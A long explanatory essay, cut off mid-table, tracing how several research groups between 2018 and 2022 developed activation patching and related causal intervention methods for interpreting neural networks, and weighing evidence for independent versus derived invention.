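# The Parallel Development of Causal Intervention Methods for Interpreting Neural Networks

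## What it means to swap an activation, and how to tell whether two groups invented it separately

Activation patching is a technique for studying how a neural network arrives at its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a value inside it with the corresponding value from a different input, and records how the output changes. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups published versions of the technique under different names. Researchers at Stanford University called theirs interchange interventions. A group spread over Harvard, the Technion in Haifa, MIT and other institutions published causal mediation analysis and then causal tracing. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California, published path patching and causal scrubbing. Judging how far each group depended on the others requires some knowledge of the technique and some rules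 about evidence.

The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that language and image researchers long studied these questions in separate communities, sometimes with similar tools, before many of them came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

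### The parts of a transformer

The groups applied their methods mostly to transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The vector at each token position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Each layer changes it only by adding to it, and does so twice.

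The first addition comes from attention. A layer has several attention heads working side by side. For a given token position, a head computes a weight for each position it has access to, forms a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the only parts that move information from one token to another. The second addition comes from the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers in the middle of that calculation are the MLP's neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write layer ℓ as

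$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

where h is the residual stream. After the last layer, a language model such as GPT-2 converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is a value the network computes internally, such as the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one attention head, or the output of a single neuron. A head's output is one term in the sum that forms the residual stream, so a researcher can replace that term and leave the others unchanged. Later layers then compute from the altered sum.

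### What a probe leaves open

Before interventions became common, researchers usually studied activations by probing. In probing, a researcher trains a second, small classifier to predict some property from a trained network's activations, for instance whether a word is a noun. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains a limitation of this method. The original network f maps an input x to an output y, and the probe g maps f's activations at some layer to a property z. The researcher trains f once, freezes it, and then measures only how well g predicts z. Because this measurement doesn't involve y, the probe's accuracy gives no evidence about whether f needed z to produce y.

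Probes can detect properties that a network does not need for its task. In an experiment that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and deleted from the activations the directions those probes relied on. They repeated this until linear probes could recover little of the property, then measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing a property that probes had predicted accurately did not reliably cause a large drop in performance.

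*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a newer pair of cases. Probes recovered spatial information from a middle layer of two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction at that layer had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL the effect was −7.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and intervening on sixteen directions at once was no more selective. The probe results alone would have suggested that both models could be steered from that layer.

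To intervene on a neural network, a researcher runs it again on the same input and replaces one activation while holding everything else fixed. Because the network is deterministic, any change in the output was caused by the replacement. Researchers can't do this with a patient or an economy because they can't rerun the same case under identical conditions.

### One swap, worked through

The Stanford AI Lab explains the operation on its blog with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network stores the sum of the first two numbers in a hidden unit, S, and the third number in a second unit, W. It then adds S and W.

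The base input, the one under study, is [1, 3, 5]. The network computes S = 4 and W = 5 and returns 9. The source input, which supplies the replacement, is [4, 5, 6]. On this input, S = 9, W = 6 and the output is 15. The researcher runs the network on the base input again, but overwrites S after step one with the 9 from the source run. W is still 5, so step two returns 9 + 5 = 14.

The result, 14, is the answer to a mixed problem, (4 + 5) + 5, and an ordinary run on either input would not produce it. A researcher who believed that S holds the sum of the first two numbers could have predicted 14. Someone who thought that S held only the second number, with the other two stored elsewhere, would have predicted 5 + 1 + 5 = 11. The swap therefore tests what the unit stands for as well as whether it matters. One match could be luck, so the Stanford AI Lab requires the network and the proposed algorithm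 to agree over all inputs before the unit counts as playing that role.

The same network illustrates the weakness of probing. We can add a third unit that copies the first input number, and have step two multiply that copy by zero. A probe on the third unit would recover the first number perfectly, but swapping the unit's value from 1 to 4 would leave the output at 9.

The replacement value need not come from a source input. In zero ablation the researcher sets the activation to zero. In mean ablation the replacement is the activation's average over a data set. Let the data set here be the two inputs above and [2, 6, 1], for which S is 8; the average of 4, 9 and 8 is 7. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the result of any such replacement in one formula,

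$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)),$$

where m is a measure of the output, z₁ the activation's natural value, z₂ the replacement, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value by hand. IE stands for indirect effect, a quantity from causal mediation analysis. On the base input the three replacements give:

| Intervention on S | Value of S | Output | Normal output minus new output |
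|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean ablation | 7 | 12 | −3 |
| Activation patching | 9 | 14 | −5 |

All three interventions are easy to interpret in an adder because each value contributes separately to the sum. They are harder to interpret in most networks. If step two divided W by S instead, setting S to zero would break the calculation whatever S stands for. More generally, an activation may never be zero on real inputs, so later layers may fail under zero ablation simply because they received something unlike anything in training. Using an average is usually less disruptive, but the average may not match any actual input either (S was never 7 in the three examples). A patched value comes from a real run, though its combination with the rest of the base run may still be new to the network.

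Patching also lets the researcher choose what to hold constant. For example, the base input might be "The Colosseum is in" and the source input "The Eiffel Tower is in". Both are in English and call for the name of a city, so whatever the model does to handle those facts happens in both runs. If replacing one head's output changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that head very probably carried the identity of the landmark. Zeroing the head would have removed everything it contributed, including any general work on grammar.

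Redundancy can mislead researchers whatever replacement they choose. If two heads each carry the landmark and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that head is unused. If the model needs both, copying only one of them from the source run may also change nothing. Groups that adopted the same basic operation therefore still had to decide which values to put in, which direction to copy and how many components to replace together. Those decisions are useful to a historian because two groups are less likely to agree on them by chance than on the idea of changing something and looking at the result.

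### Multiple discovery

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples", and discoveries made only once "singletons". In passages of *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton (1961) argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look unique, and that singletons need special explanation. The usual assumption had been that multiples were the curiosities. Many of the chemist Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) explained that researchers working far apart make the same discoveries because they share accumulated knowledge and tools, and their attention is drawn to the same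 problems. He also cautioned that historians see the people who solved a problem but rarely the ones who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many attempts it takes to make a discovery "inevitable".

Independent discovery is much rarer in counts of ordinary research than Merton's thesis might suggest. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of these counts. For about 2.9% of the protein structures in one large database, two teams had worked independently on the same or a closely related protein. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that a rival beats a given project to publication about 2.5% of the time, and the rate for American patents is near 0.02%. These figures are averages over all ideas, and the rate can vary widely between ideas. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier work, and counted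 papers displacing the same work as one multiple. Merton's model had treated multiples as roughly following a Poisson distribution, which is what chance would produce at a steady rate, but the study found a long tail of ideas with far more discoverers than the model allows. The general rate can therefore be low even if the rate for a few ideas is high. Activation patching may have been one of those ideas, but the statistics cannot establish that for any particular pair of papers.

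### Four grades of independence

"Independent" covers too much to be useful undivided. Four grades are enough for the present case.

Separate invention is the strictest category. It requires that neither group had learned of the other's version, in print or by word of mouth, and that the two groups had not both taken the decisive step from the same third party. The standard example is Newton's and Leibniz's invention of calculus.

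Separate use of a common source is a weaker grade of independence, in which the groups had no contact but drew the central idea from the same earlier work. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, whom Li and colleagues count as a multiple, both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Borrowing from a neighbouring field often fits this grade. Painter and colleagues, whose work Clancy summarises, found that 197 of 3,488 lasting new technical terms in evolutionary medicine first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, typically because several people had noticed that a concept from elsewhere would be useful. This grade is important for methods that come out of causal statistics, because the basic ideas were in textbooks long before anyone applied them to a transformer.

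Development with knowledge of the other work means that a group had heard of the earlier method but reached its own by a different route, without building on it. This is the hardest grade to establish because it depends on whether the group used what it knew. Direct derivation means that a group modified or extended an existing method, which authors usually acknowledge.

Each grade of independence applies to a pair of works and one stated ingredient of the method. Two groups may have separately thought of copying an activation between runs, while one took its way of scoring the result from the other, so whether "the method" was independent has no single answer. If the ingredient is described too vaguely, different methods count as the same invention even when all they share is changing a hidden unit.

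### What the evidence can show

Most of the dates in this history are those of preprints, papers that authors post online before or without formal review. A preprint's date is the latest its authors can have had the idea. They may have had it months earlier, since experiments take time, and drafts and talks may have circulated before the preprint appeared. Protein researchers have a better record because they deposit finished structures confidentially before publication, but interpretability has no such register. If two preprints appear days apart, it is unlikely that one group read the other's and then ran its own experiments, though the groups may still have discussed the idea months earlier.

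A citation shows that the authors knew of a work by the time of that version, but not when they learned of it. The journal received *Probing Classifiers* on 4 March 2021, received a revision on 31 July and accepted it on 8 September, so a reference in the printed text may have been added at any of those stages. Comparing versions can sometimes show which. A citation also does not prove that one work grew out of the other. Authors who discover late that someone else has done similar work will often cite it out of courtesy or because a reviewer asks. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes how such citations cause the disruption index, which Li and colleagues use, to classify a simultaneous discovery as an ordinary successor.

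Missing citations are even weaker evidence. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov mentions several studies that intervene on networks without using probes, but only in a footnote, as outside the article's scope. One of them is the 2020 paper on causal mediation analysis, which Belinkov co-wrote. Without that footnote, a reader who assumed that uncited work was unknown to the author would have been wrong about this paper. People also omit work that they consider common knowledge, think too remote, or forgot.

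Shared references are more informative. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, wanted it partly to catch unwitting duplication. In *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* (2004), he recalls often finding duplicates by looking for papers that cite the same earlier works. Two groups that never cite each other but rely on the same textbook are candidates for the common-source grade.

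A shared author rules out separate invention, because that person knew about the earlier paper while working on the later one. The remaining question is whether the later work was derived directly from the earlier work or only developed with knowledge of it. A shared institution or supervisor makes contact likely but does not prove it.

That leaves the researchers' own statements, which are often the only evidence about private conversations. They deserve the most weight when they go against the speaker's interest, as when someone admits to having missed earlier work. Claims of indifference to credit deserve less weight. Merton cites the surgeon W. S. Halsted, whom Harvey Cushing described as indifferent to priority. The same book contains a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

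### The works in question

- April 2020: Vig and colleagues, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*.
- 2020: Geiger, Richardson and Potts, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, an early use of interchange interventions.
- 2021: Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the theory behind interchange interventions.
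- February 2022: Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, on causal tracing.
- November 2022: Wang and colleagues, *Interpretability in the Wild*, on path patching.
- December 2022: Chan and colleagues, *Causal Scrubbing*.
- April 2023: Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*.

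## Earlier interventions and the conditions that made 2020 likely, 2018 to 2020

The list above begins in April 2020, but at least four groups were already changing activations inside trained networks in the second half of 2018. They differed mainly in where they got the new values. One group used activation patching, copying the values from a run on another input.

### Nudging, setting and switching off

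In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied how a language model makes a verb agree with its subject. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in two vectors, a hidden activation and a memory cell. They trained probes to predict from the network's state whether the verb should be singular or plural. When the model went on to prefer the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

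The researchers therefore stopped the network right after the subject and ran the probes. They computed the gradient of each probe's error to find which change in the activations would bring the probe closer to the correct answer, then moved the activations a small step in that direction and let the network process the rest of the sentence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network had originally scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the correction, it scored "suggests" clearly higher, while its scores for the other words barely changed.

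Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set had only 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, so the gains amount to three ordinary sentences and 18 nonsense ones. The method also requires the right answer in advance. It is valuable as causal evidence because moving the activations along a direction that a probe had found changed what the model did several words later.

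Three months later Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, set single neurons to chosen values in systems that translate from English. To change the tense of a verb, they found the neuron that best predicted tense and overwrote its activation at that word with

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the tense the word had, μ₂ its average for the tense they wanted, and β a number they could adjust. With β = −1 the neuron receives exactly the average for the wanted tense. In an English–Spanish system, changing one neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. The best results for singular and plural (37%) and for grammatical gender (21%) took five neurons each, and the researchers suspected that the network spreads these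 properties over more neurons.

They introduced the experiment with an example of bias in Google Translate, which had rendered Turkish sentences that don't specify gender as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied the same bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), using prompts such as "The nurse said that". Belinkov was a joint first author of both papers.

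David Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, worked on images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a picture. Each unit in one of its layers is a channel, a grid of activations that covers the picture. Using a program that labels the objects in an image, the researchers found units whose activity coincided with, say, trees. They then tested whether those units produced the trees, by forcing them to zero or to a fixed constant. Their measure was the average causal effect,

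$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})],$$

where s_c marks the presence of object class c in an image, x_on is the image with the units forced on, and x_off the image with the units at zero.

Switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but the same method only shrank tables and chairs. Turning on a set of door units added a door to a building but not to the sky or a tree, so the later layers must combine the units with their surroundings. The researchers also switched off 20 units they had linked to visual flaws. This reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. One of the researchers, David Bau, later helped develop causal tracing for language models.

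In these three experiments, the researchers calculated the new value from a label, an average or a constant. None of them inserted a value the network had computed on a single other input.

### Mixing two generated images

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) tried to discover, without labels, whether a generator has modules, such as one group of channels for hair and another for the background. They noted that *GAN Dissection*, which had appeared a month earlier, needed labelled images to find meaningful units. They worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, where their co-author Bernhard Schölkopf leads research on causal inference.

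They called their procedure hybridization. It has four steps:

1. Draw two random vectors, z₁ and z₂, and run the generator on each. The results are two pictures, Original 1 and Original 2.
2. Choose a layer and a group of its channels, E. Store the activations of E from the run that produced Original 2, and the activations of all the layer's other channels from the run that produced Original 1.
3. Join the two sets, so that every channel in the layer has a value.
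4. Compute the remaining layers from this mixed layer. The output is a hybrid picture.

Original 1 is the output for the base input, and Original 2 is the output for the source input. Step 3 overwrites part of the base run with the matching part of the source run.

To measure what a group of channels does, the researchers repeated the swap over many random pairs and computed an influence map:

$$\mathrm{IM}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_1}\,\bigl|\,Y_{E \leftarrow v(z_2)}(z_1) - Y(z_1)\,\bigr|.$$

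Here Y(z₁) is the unaltered picture, v(z₂) stands for the stored activations of E, and the first term inside the bars is the hybrid. The calculation runs separately for every pixel. It uses absolute values because a swap may brighten a pixel in one pair and darken it in another. If a pixel goes from 0.3 to 0.5 in one pair and from 0.6 to 0.4 in another, the changes average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.2.

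The researchers first made such a map for each channel alone. They smoothed the maps, kept the most affected quarter of the pixels, and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates many maps as sums of a few templates. They then assigned each channel to the group whose template contributed most to its map.

The researchers tried this on four generators. In a variational autoencoder, a generator that learns by compressing and rebuilding images, the channels for celebrity portraits fell into three groups: background, face and hair. When the researchers repeated the grouping on different parts of the data, over 90% of the channels that both runs shared fell into the same group. With four groups, the agreement dropped considerably. Swapping the face group put one portrait's facial features into another and left the hair as it was, without a visible seam. A simple GAN gave similar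 results.

BEGAN, which generates sharper portraits, was harder to change. The researchers obtained noticeable effects only when they swapped channels of the same group in two successive layers, probably, they thought, because BEGAN has more layers. The same was true of BigGAN, which generates a thousand kinds of object and which they used to mix pictures of different classes. A hybrid of a cock and an ostrich kept nearly the same bird but changed the background, and mixing a koala with a teddy bear produced, among other things, a teddy bear in a tree.

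The group also defined formally when such a swap is legitimate. They call an intervention faithful if the generator could have produced the resulting picture without it. A set of channels is modular if any values it can take can occur, in some ordinary run, alongside any values the remaining channels can take. They proved that any change to a modular set that keeps it within its normal range is faithful. Swapping a modular set therefore avoids the unfamiliar combinations of values that patching can otherwise produce.

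Hybridization is the same operation as activation patching, and it measures the same quantity. If we take the change from z₁ to z₂ as the treatment, the difference inside the bars is an indirect effect, because only the chosen channels take the values they would have under the treatment. Besserve and colleagues instead described it as a unit-level causal effect, a term from the statistics of experiments.

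They used the operation differently, on random pairs of pictures. Original 1 and Original 2 therefore differed in many ways at once, whereas a language researcher can choose two sentences that differ in one word. The influence map shows how much a picture changes and where, but not whether it changes in the way a hypothesis predicts. The hybrids come closer to testing a hypothesis, since swapping the hair group should transfer hair, but the researchers judged the results mostly by eye. They had no equivalent of the proposed algorithm that makes a swap an interchange intervention.

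None of the main language papers of 2020 cites the Tübingen work. It is missing from the reference lists of both the mediation paper by Vig and colleagues and *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), by Geiger, Richardson and Potts. Its absence from the mediation paper is a little more telling, because that list comes from an expanded version prepared after the conference paper. Vig and colleagues had extra time to learn of the Tübingen work, and they did add other causal studies.

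Even so, the omission does not prove that Vig and colleagues were unaware of it. The same list omits Anthony Bau and colleagues' paper, which Belinkov co-wrote. It also omits *GAN Dissection*, although Hendrik Strobelt, who co-wrote that paper, had published several times with Gehrmann. Vig and colleagues may have limited their survey to language. No shared author or acknowledgement connects the Tübingen group to either language group, so it most likely invented the swap independently of them. Alternatively, all three groups may each have drawn on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, which they all cite.

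### Erasing instead of swapping

In May and June 2020, within weeks of the main language papers, two groups in Israel posted methods that intervene on BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in masked words and released in 2018. Both groups removed information from the model instead of replacing it.

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, wanted to know how much a concept such as adjectives, gender or race affects a text classifier. The difficulty is that concepts occur together. If reviewers of a certain politician use harsh adjectives, a classifier may seem to react to the politician when it reacts to the adjectives. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of BERT to forget one concept and remember another. In simplified form, they minimized

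$$L = L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{sentences}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda L_{\text{treated}}.$$

The first two terms are the errors on BERT's usual training tasks, predicting masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. L_control is the error in predicting the concept to keep. L_treated is the error of an added classifier that predicts the concept to forget, for instance whether a masked word is an adjective. The classifier is trained to reduce this error, while the rest of BERT is trained to increase it. λ sets how strongly BERT is pushed to forget the concept.

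The effect of the concept is the difference between the classifier's predictions with the original BERT and with the altered copy. If the probabilities of three classes for a text change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect on that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. In three of their four cases, the researchers could also compute the true effect from pairs of texts with and without the concept, such as "It's a lovely table" and "It's a table". They found that the altered copy could estimate this effect if they chose the added tasks carefully.

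Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, the deletion experiment that Belinkov reviewed, changed BERT's activations but not its weights. In each round, they trained a linear probe and projected the activations onto the space in which that probe could detect nothing. They stopped when a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They also deleted the same number of random directions, to check that the damage did not come merely from the amount deleted. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and before any deletion it predicted about 94% of words correctly when the word itself was in the input.

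| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) | Word accuracy after targeted deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
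| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses the information probes detect is for part of speech, where targeted deletion did far more damage than random deletion. Probes could also find phrase boundaries with good accuracy, yet deleting that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak because the procedure deleted nearly the whole space, and random deletion on the same scale did almost as much damage.

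When the researchers masked the words, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Feder and colleagues tested the same deletion technique and found that it tends to overestimate a concept's effect because it does not protect other concepts that occur alongside the deleted one.

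Both methods are forms of ablation. Amnesic probing sets activations to zero along certain directions, much as zero ablation does for a whole component, and CausaLM produces a different network with different weights. Neither takes values from a second, source input. Deleting part-of-speech information can show that BERT needs it to predict words, but not whether BERT would treat a noun as a verb if it received a verb's value for part of speech, which a swap does test.

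Both groups gave reasons for avoiding the paired inputs that a swap requires. Feder and colleagues considered it intractable in most cases to write or generate a second text that differs in only one concept, and they criticized Vig and colleagues for depending on sentences constructed by hand. Elazar and colleagues called changing the input "non-trivial", and they thought it more efficient to edit a whole representation than to test hundreds of neurons.

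### What the 2020 groups had in common

Four language research groups published causal interventions between April and June 2020. Their papers show that the groups had several things in common, but how much these contributed to the timing can only be inferred.

All four groups worked on models that other people had trained and released. Vig and colleagues used GPT-2 in several sizes and later added BERT and other models, while the other three groups used BERT. Three of the four also cite Hugging Face's Transformers, a 2019 software library that loads many released models through one interface and can return their internal activations. This probably made the experiments easier, since a group no longer had to train a large model or write its own code to read one. But the 2018 experimenters already had released models. Giulianelli and colleagues used another group's LSTM, and Besserve and colleagues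 downloaded BEGAN and BigGAN, so ease alone does not explain why the idea came when it did. The difference by 2020 was that language researchers had freely available transformers that many of them wanted to understand.

Doubts about probing are better documented as a motive, because the researchers give them as a reason for intervening. Belinkov and James Glass objected in a 2019 survey that probes show only correlation. That same year, John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed that probes can score well even on randomly assigned labels. Vig and colleagues cite both works, as do Geiger and colleagues. Geiger and colleagues followed Hewitt and Liang's advice on designing probes, but turned to interventions because even a well-designed probe could not settle whether BERT used the information it found. Elazar and colleagues also start from Hewitt and Liang's result. Feder and colleagues had a somewhat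 different worry, about concepts that occur together in texts.

These doubts came from people in or near the two groups. Belinkov belonged to the mediation group, and Hewitt and Liang were at Stanford, as Geiger was. When Geiger and colleagues cited Belinkov and Glass, they took an argument but not a method from a member of the other group. Researchers also didn't need the 2019 papers to start intervening, since Giulianelli and colleagues had set out to demonstrate a causal role the year before.

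They presented that work at the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural language models held in Brussels in 2018. Vig and Belinkov published a paper on attention at the next one, in Florence in 2019. The mediation group and the Stanford group both cite papers from these two meetings, including the one by Giulianelli and colleagues. The workshop is therefore a documented source of knowledge the two groups shared, particularly the idea that one can alter a language model's hidden state and watch the effect on its output. It is unknown whether members of the two groups discussed copying activations there. A small specialist meeting helps explain why several groups worked on the same question at once, but it also makes it harder to assume they had no contact.

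The groups knew of one another by the time they revised their papers, though not necessarily when the experiments began. In the revised version of their paper, Elazar and colleagues thank both Belinkov and Uri Shalit, a co-author of CausaLM, for comments, and they describe CausaLM as concurrent work. Feder and colleagues claim to be the first to explain language models with causal inference, with Vig and colleagues as the one exception. The expanded mediation paper cites both CausaLM and amnesic probing, which appeared after the original April preprint, so those citations must be later additions.

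The mediation and Stanford groups also share Pearl's 2001 paper *Direct and indirect effects* as a source. It defines the effect of giving an intermediate variable the value it would have had under a different treatment. Applying that definition to a neural network leads almost directly to a swap, so the paper is a strong candidate for the common-source grade of independence.

The other shared conditions (released models, convenient software and distrust of probes) can explain why four groups intervened on the activations of language models around 2020, but not why two of them copied values from a run on another input while the other two erased information. Besserve and colleagues had already swapped activations in 2018, without language models and for reasons unrelated to the dispute over probing.

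## Mediation analysis of gender bias in language models, April 2020

Medical statisticians often want to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, illustrates the problem with an example from Pearl. A drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that comes through the aspirin, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken while on it. Nobody can observe that amount in someone who never took the drug, so statisticians have to estimate it under assumptions that are hard to check.

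Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for answering such questions. The group treated an edit to a sentence as the drug, a neuron or an attention head as the aspirin, and the model's preference for one pronoun over another as the recovery. They could run the experiment that the doctor cannot because they could rerun the model at will.

### An NLP group with a statistician

Seven people wrote the paper. Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann and Yonatan Belinkov, who share first authorship, worked in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Vig had already published visualizations of attention heads, and did the research at the Palo Alto Research Center before moving to Salesforce. Gehrmann and Belinkov were at Harvard, as were the computational linguist Stuart Shieber and two optimization researchers, Sharon Qian and Yaron Singer. Qian and Singer had studied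 algorithms for picking a good subset from a large collection, which the group needed to choose sets of heads.

The remaining author, Daniel Nevo, specialized in causal inference. Tel Aviv University's page *Dr. Daniel Nevo* lists his main research areas as causal inference and survival analysis in biomedical settings. His curriculum vitae (Nevo, 2023) lists a doctorate in statistics, a postdoctoral position in biostatistics and epidemiology at Harvard from 2015 to 2018, a 2017 paper on estimating the share of an effect that passes through a mediator, and a 2018 conference poster on mediation analysis. He taught a graduate course on causal inference in 2019. His publication list includes only one paper about language models, the gender bias paper.

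"NLP" therefore describes the group better than "causal inference". The lead authors, the models and the data all came from NLP, and the paper applies Pearl's definitions but adds little statistical theory. But one member had published on mediation analysis three years earlier, so the group knew the method first-hand. The acknowledgements list only funders, so they don't show whether Nevo suggested the idea or joined after the others had chosen it.

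### From a biased pronoun to an indirect effect

For the prompt "The nurse said that", "she" is the stereotypical continuation and "he" the anti-stereotypical one. Vig and colleagues defined the bias measure for a prompt u as

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical} \mid u)}.$$

A value of y below 1 means that the model gives the stereotypical pronoun a higher probability, and a value of 1 means that it gives both pronouns the same probability. In the paper's example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y = 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14.

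The treatment is an edit they call set-gender. It replaces the profession with a word of fixed gender that goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". The alternative, null, leaves the sentence as it is. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", and y rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, averaged over all prompts:

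$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right].$$

For the nurse prompt alone it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6 (93.8 without the intermediate rounding). The group divided by the original value because y varies so much between prompts.

They then split the effect with respect to a mediator z, which may be a neuron, a head or a whole set of either. The natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are

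$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{set-gender},\,z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right].$$

In each numerator, the first subscript gives the input sentence and the second gives the value of the mediator. "Natural" means the mediator takes the value it would have had for that particular prompt, rather than one fixed value for all prompts.

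Computing a neuron's indirect effect takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The nurse said that" to get the normal y, then on "The man said that" to record the neuron's activation at the word "man". In the third run, the researcher uses the nurse sentence again but replaces the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the recorded value, then lets the later layers run as usual. If y rises from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect on this prompt is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. This procedure is activation patching, with the nurse sentence as the base input and the man sentence as the source input. To compute the direct effect, the researcher instead runs the model on the man sentence while holding the neuron at its value from the nurse sentence.

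For attention heads, the group used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A model that resolves "she" to the nurse is likely to continue with "was caring", and one that resolves it to the farmer with "was screaming". The edit changes "she" to "he". The mediator is the head's attention weights rather than its output. Copying these weights from the edited sentence into the run on the original makes the head attend from "she" as it would from "he".

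### The experiments

The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, for a total of 2,873 prompts. The group kept only professions that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, so that the base and source sentences line up. For the attention heads, they adapted two existing tests of gender bias, Winobias (160 development sentences and 130 test sentences) and Winogender (44 sentences). Their main results leave out sentences on which the edit had a negative total effect, as well as the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest effects. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias development sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

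The researchers tested five released versions of GPT-2, from a compressed "distilled" model to the largest (XL), and used a small version with random weights as a control.

| GPT-2 version | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, professions | Neurons' separate indirect effects added up, professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 0.066 | 0.117 | not given |
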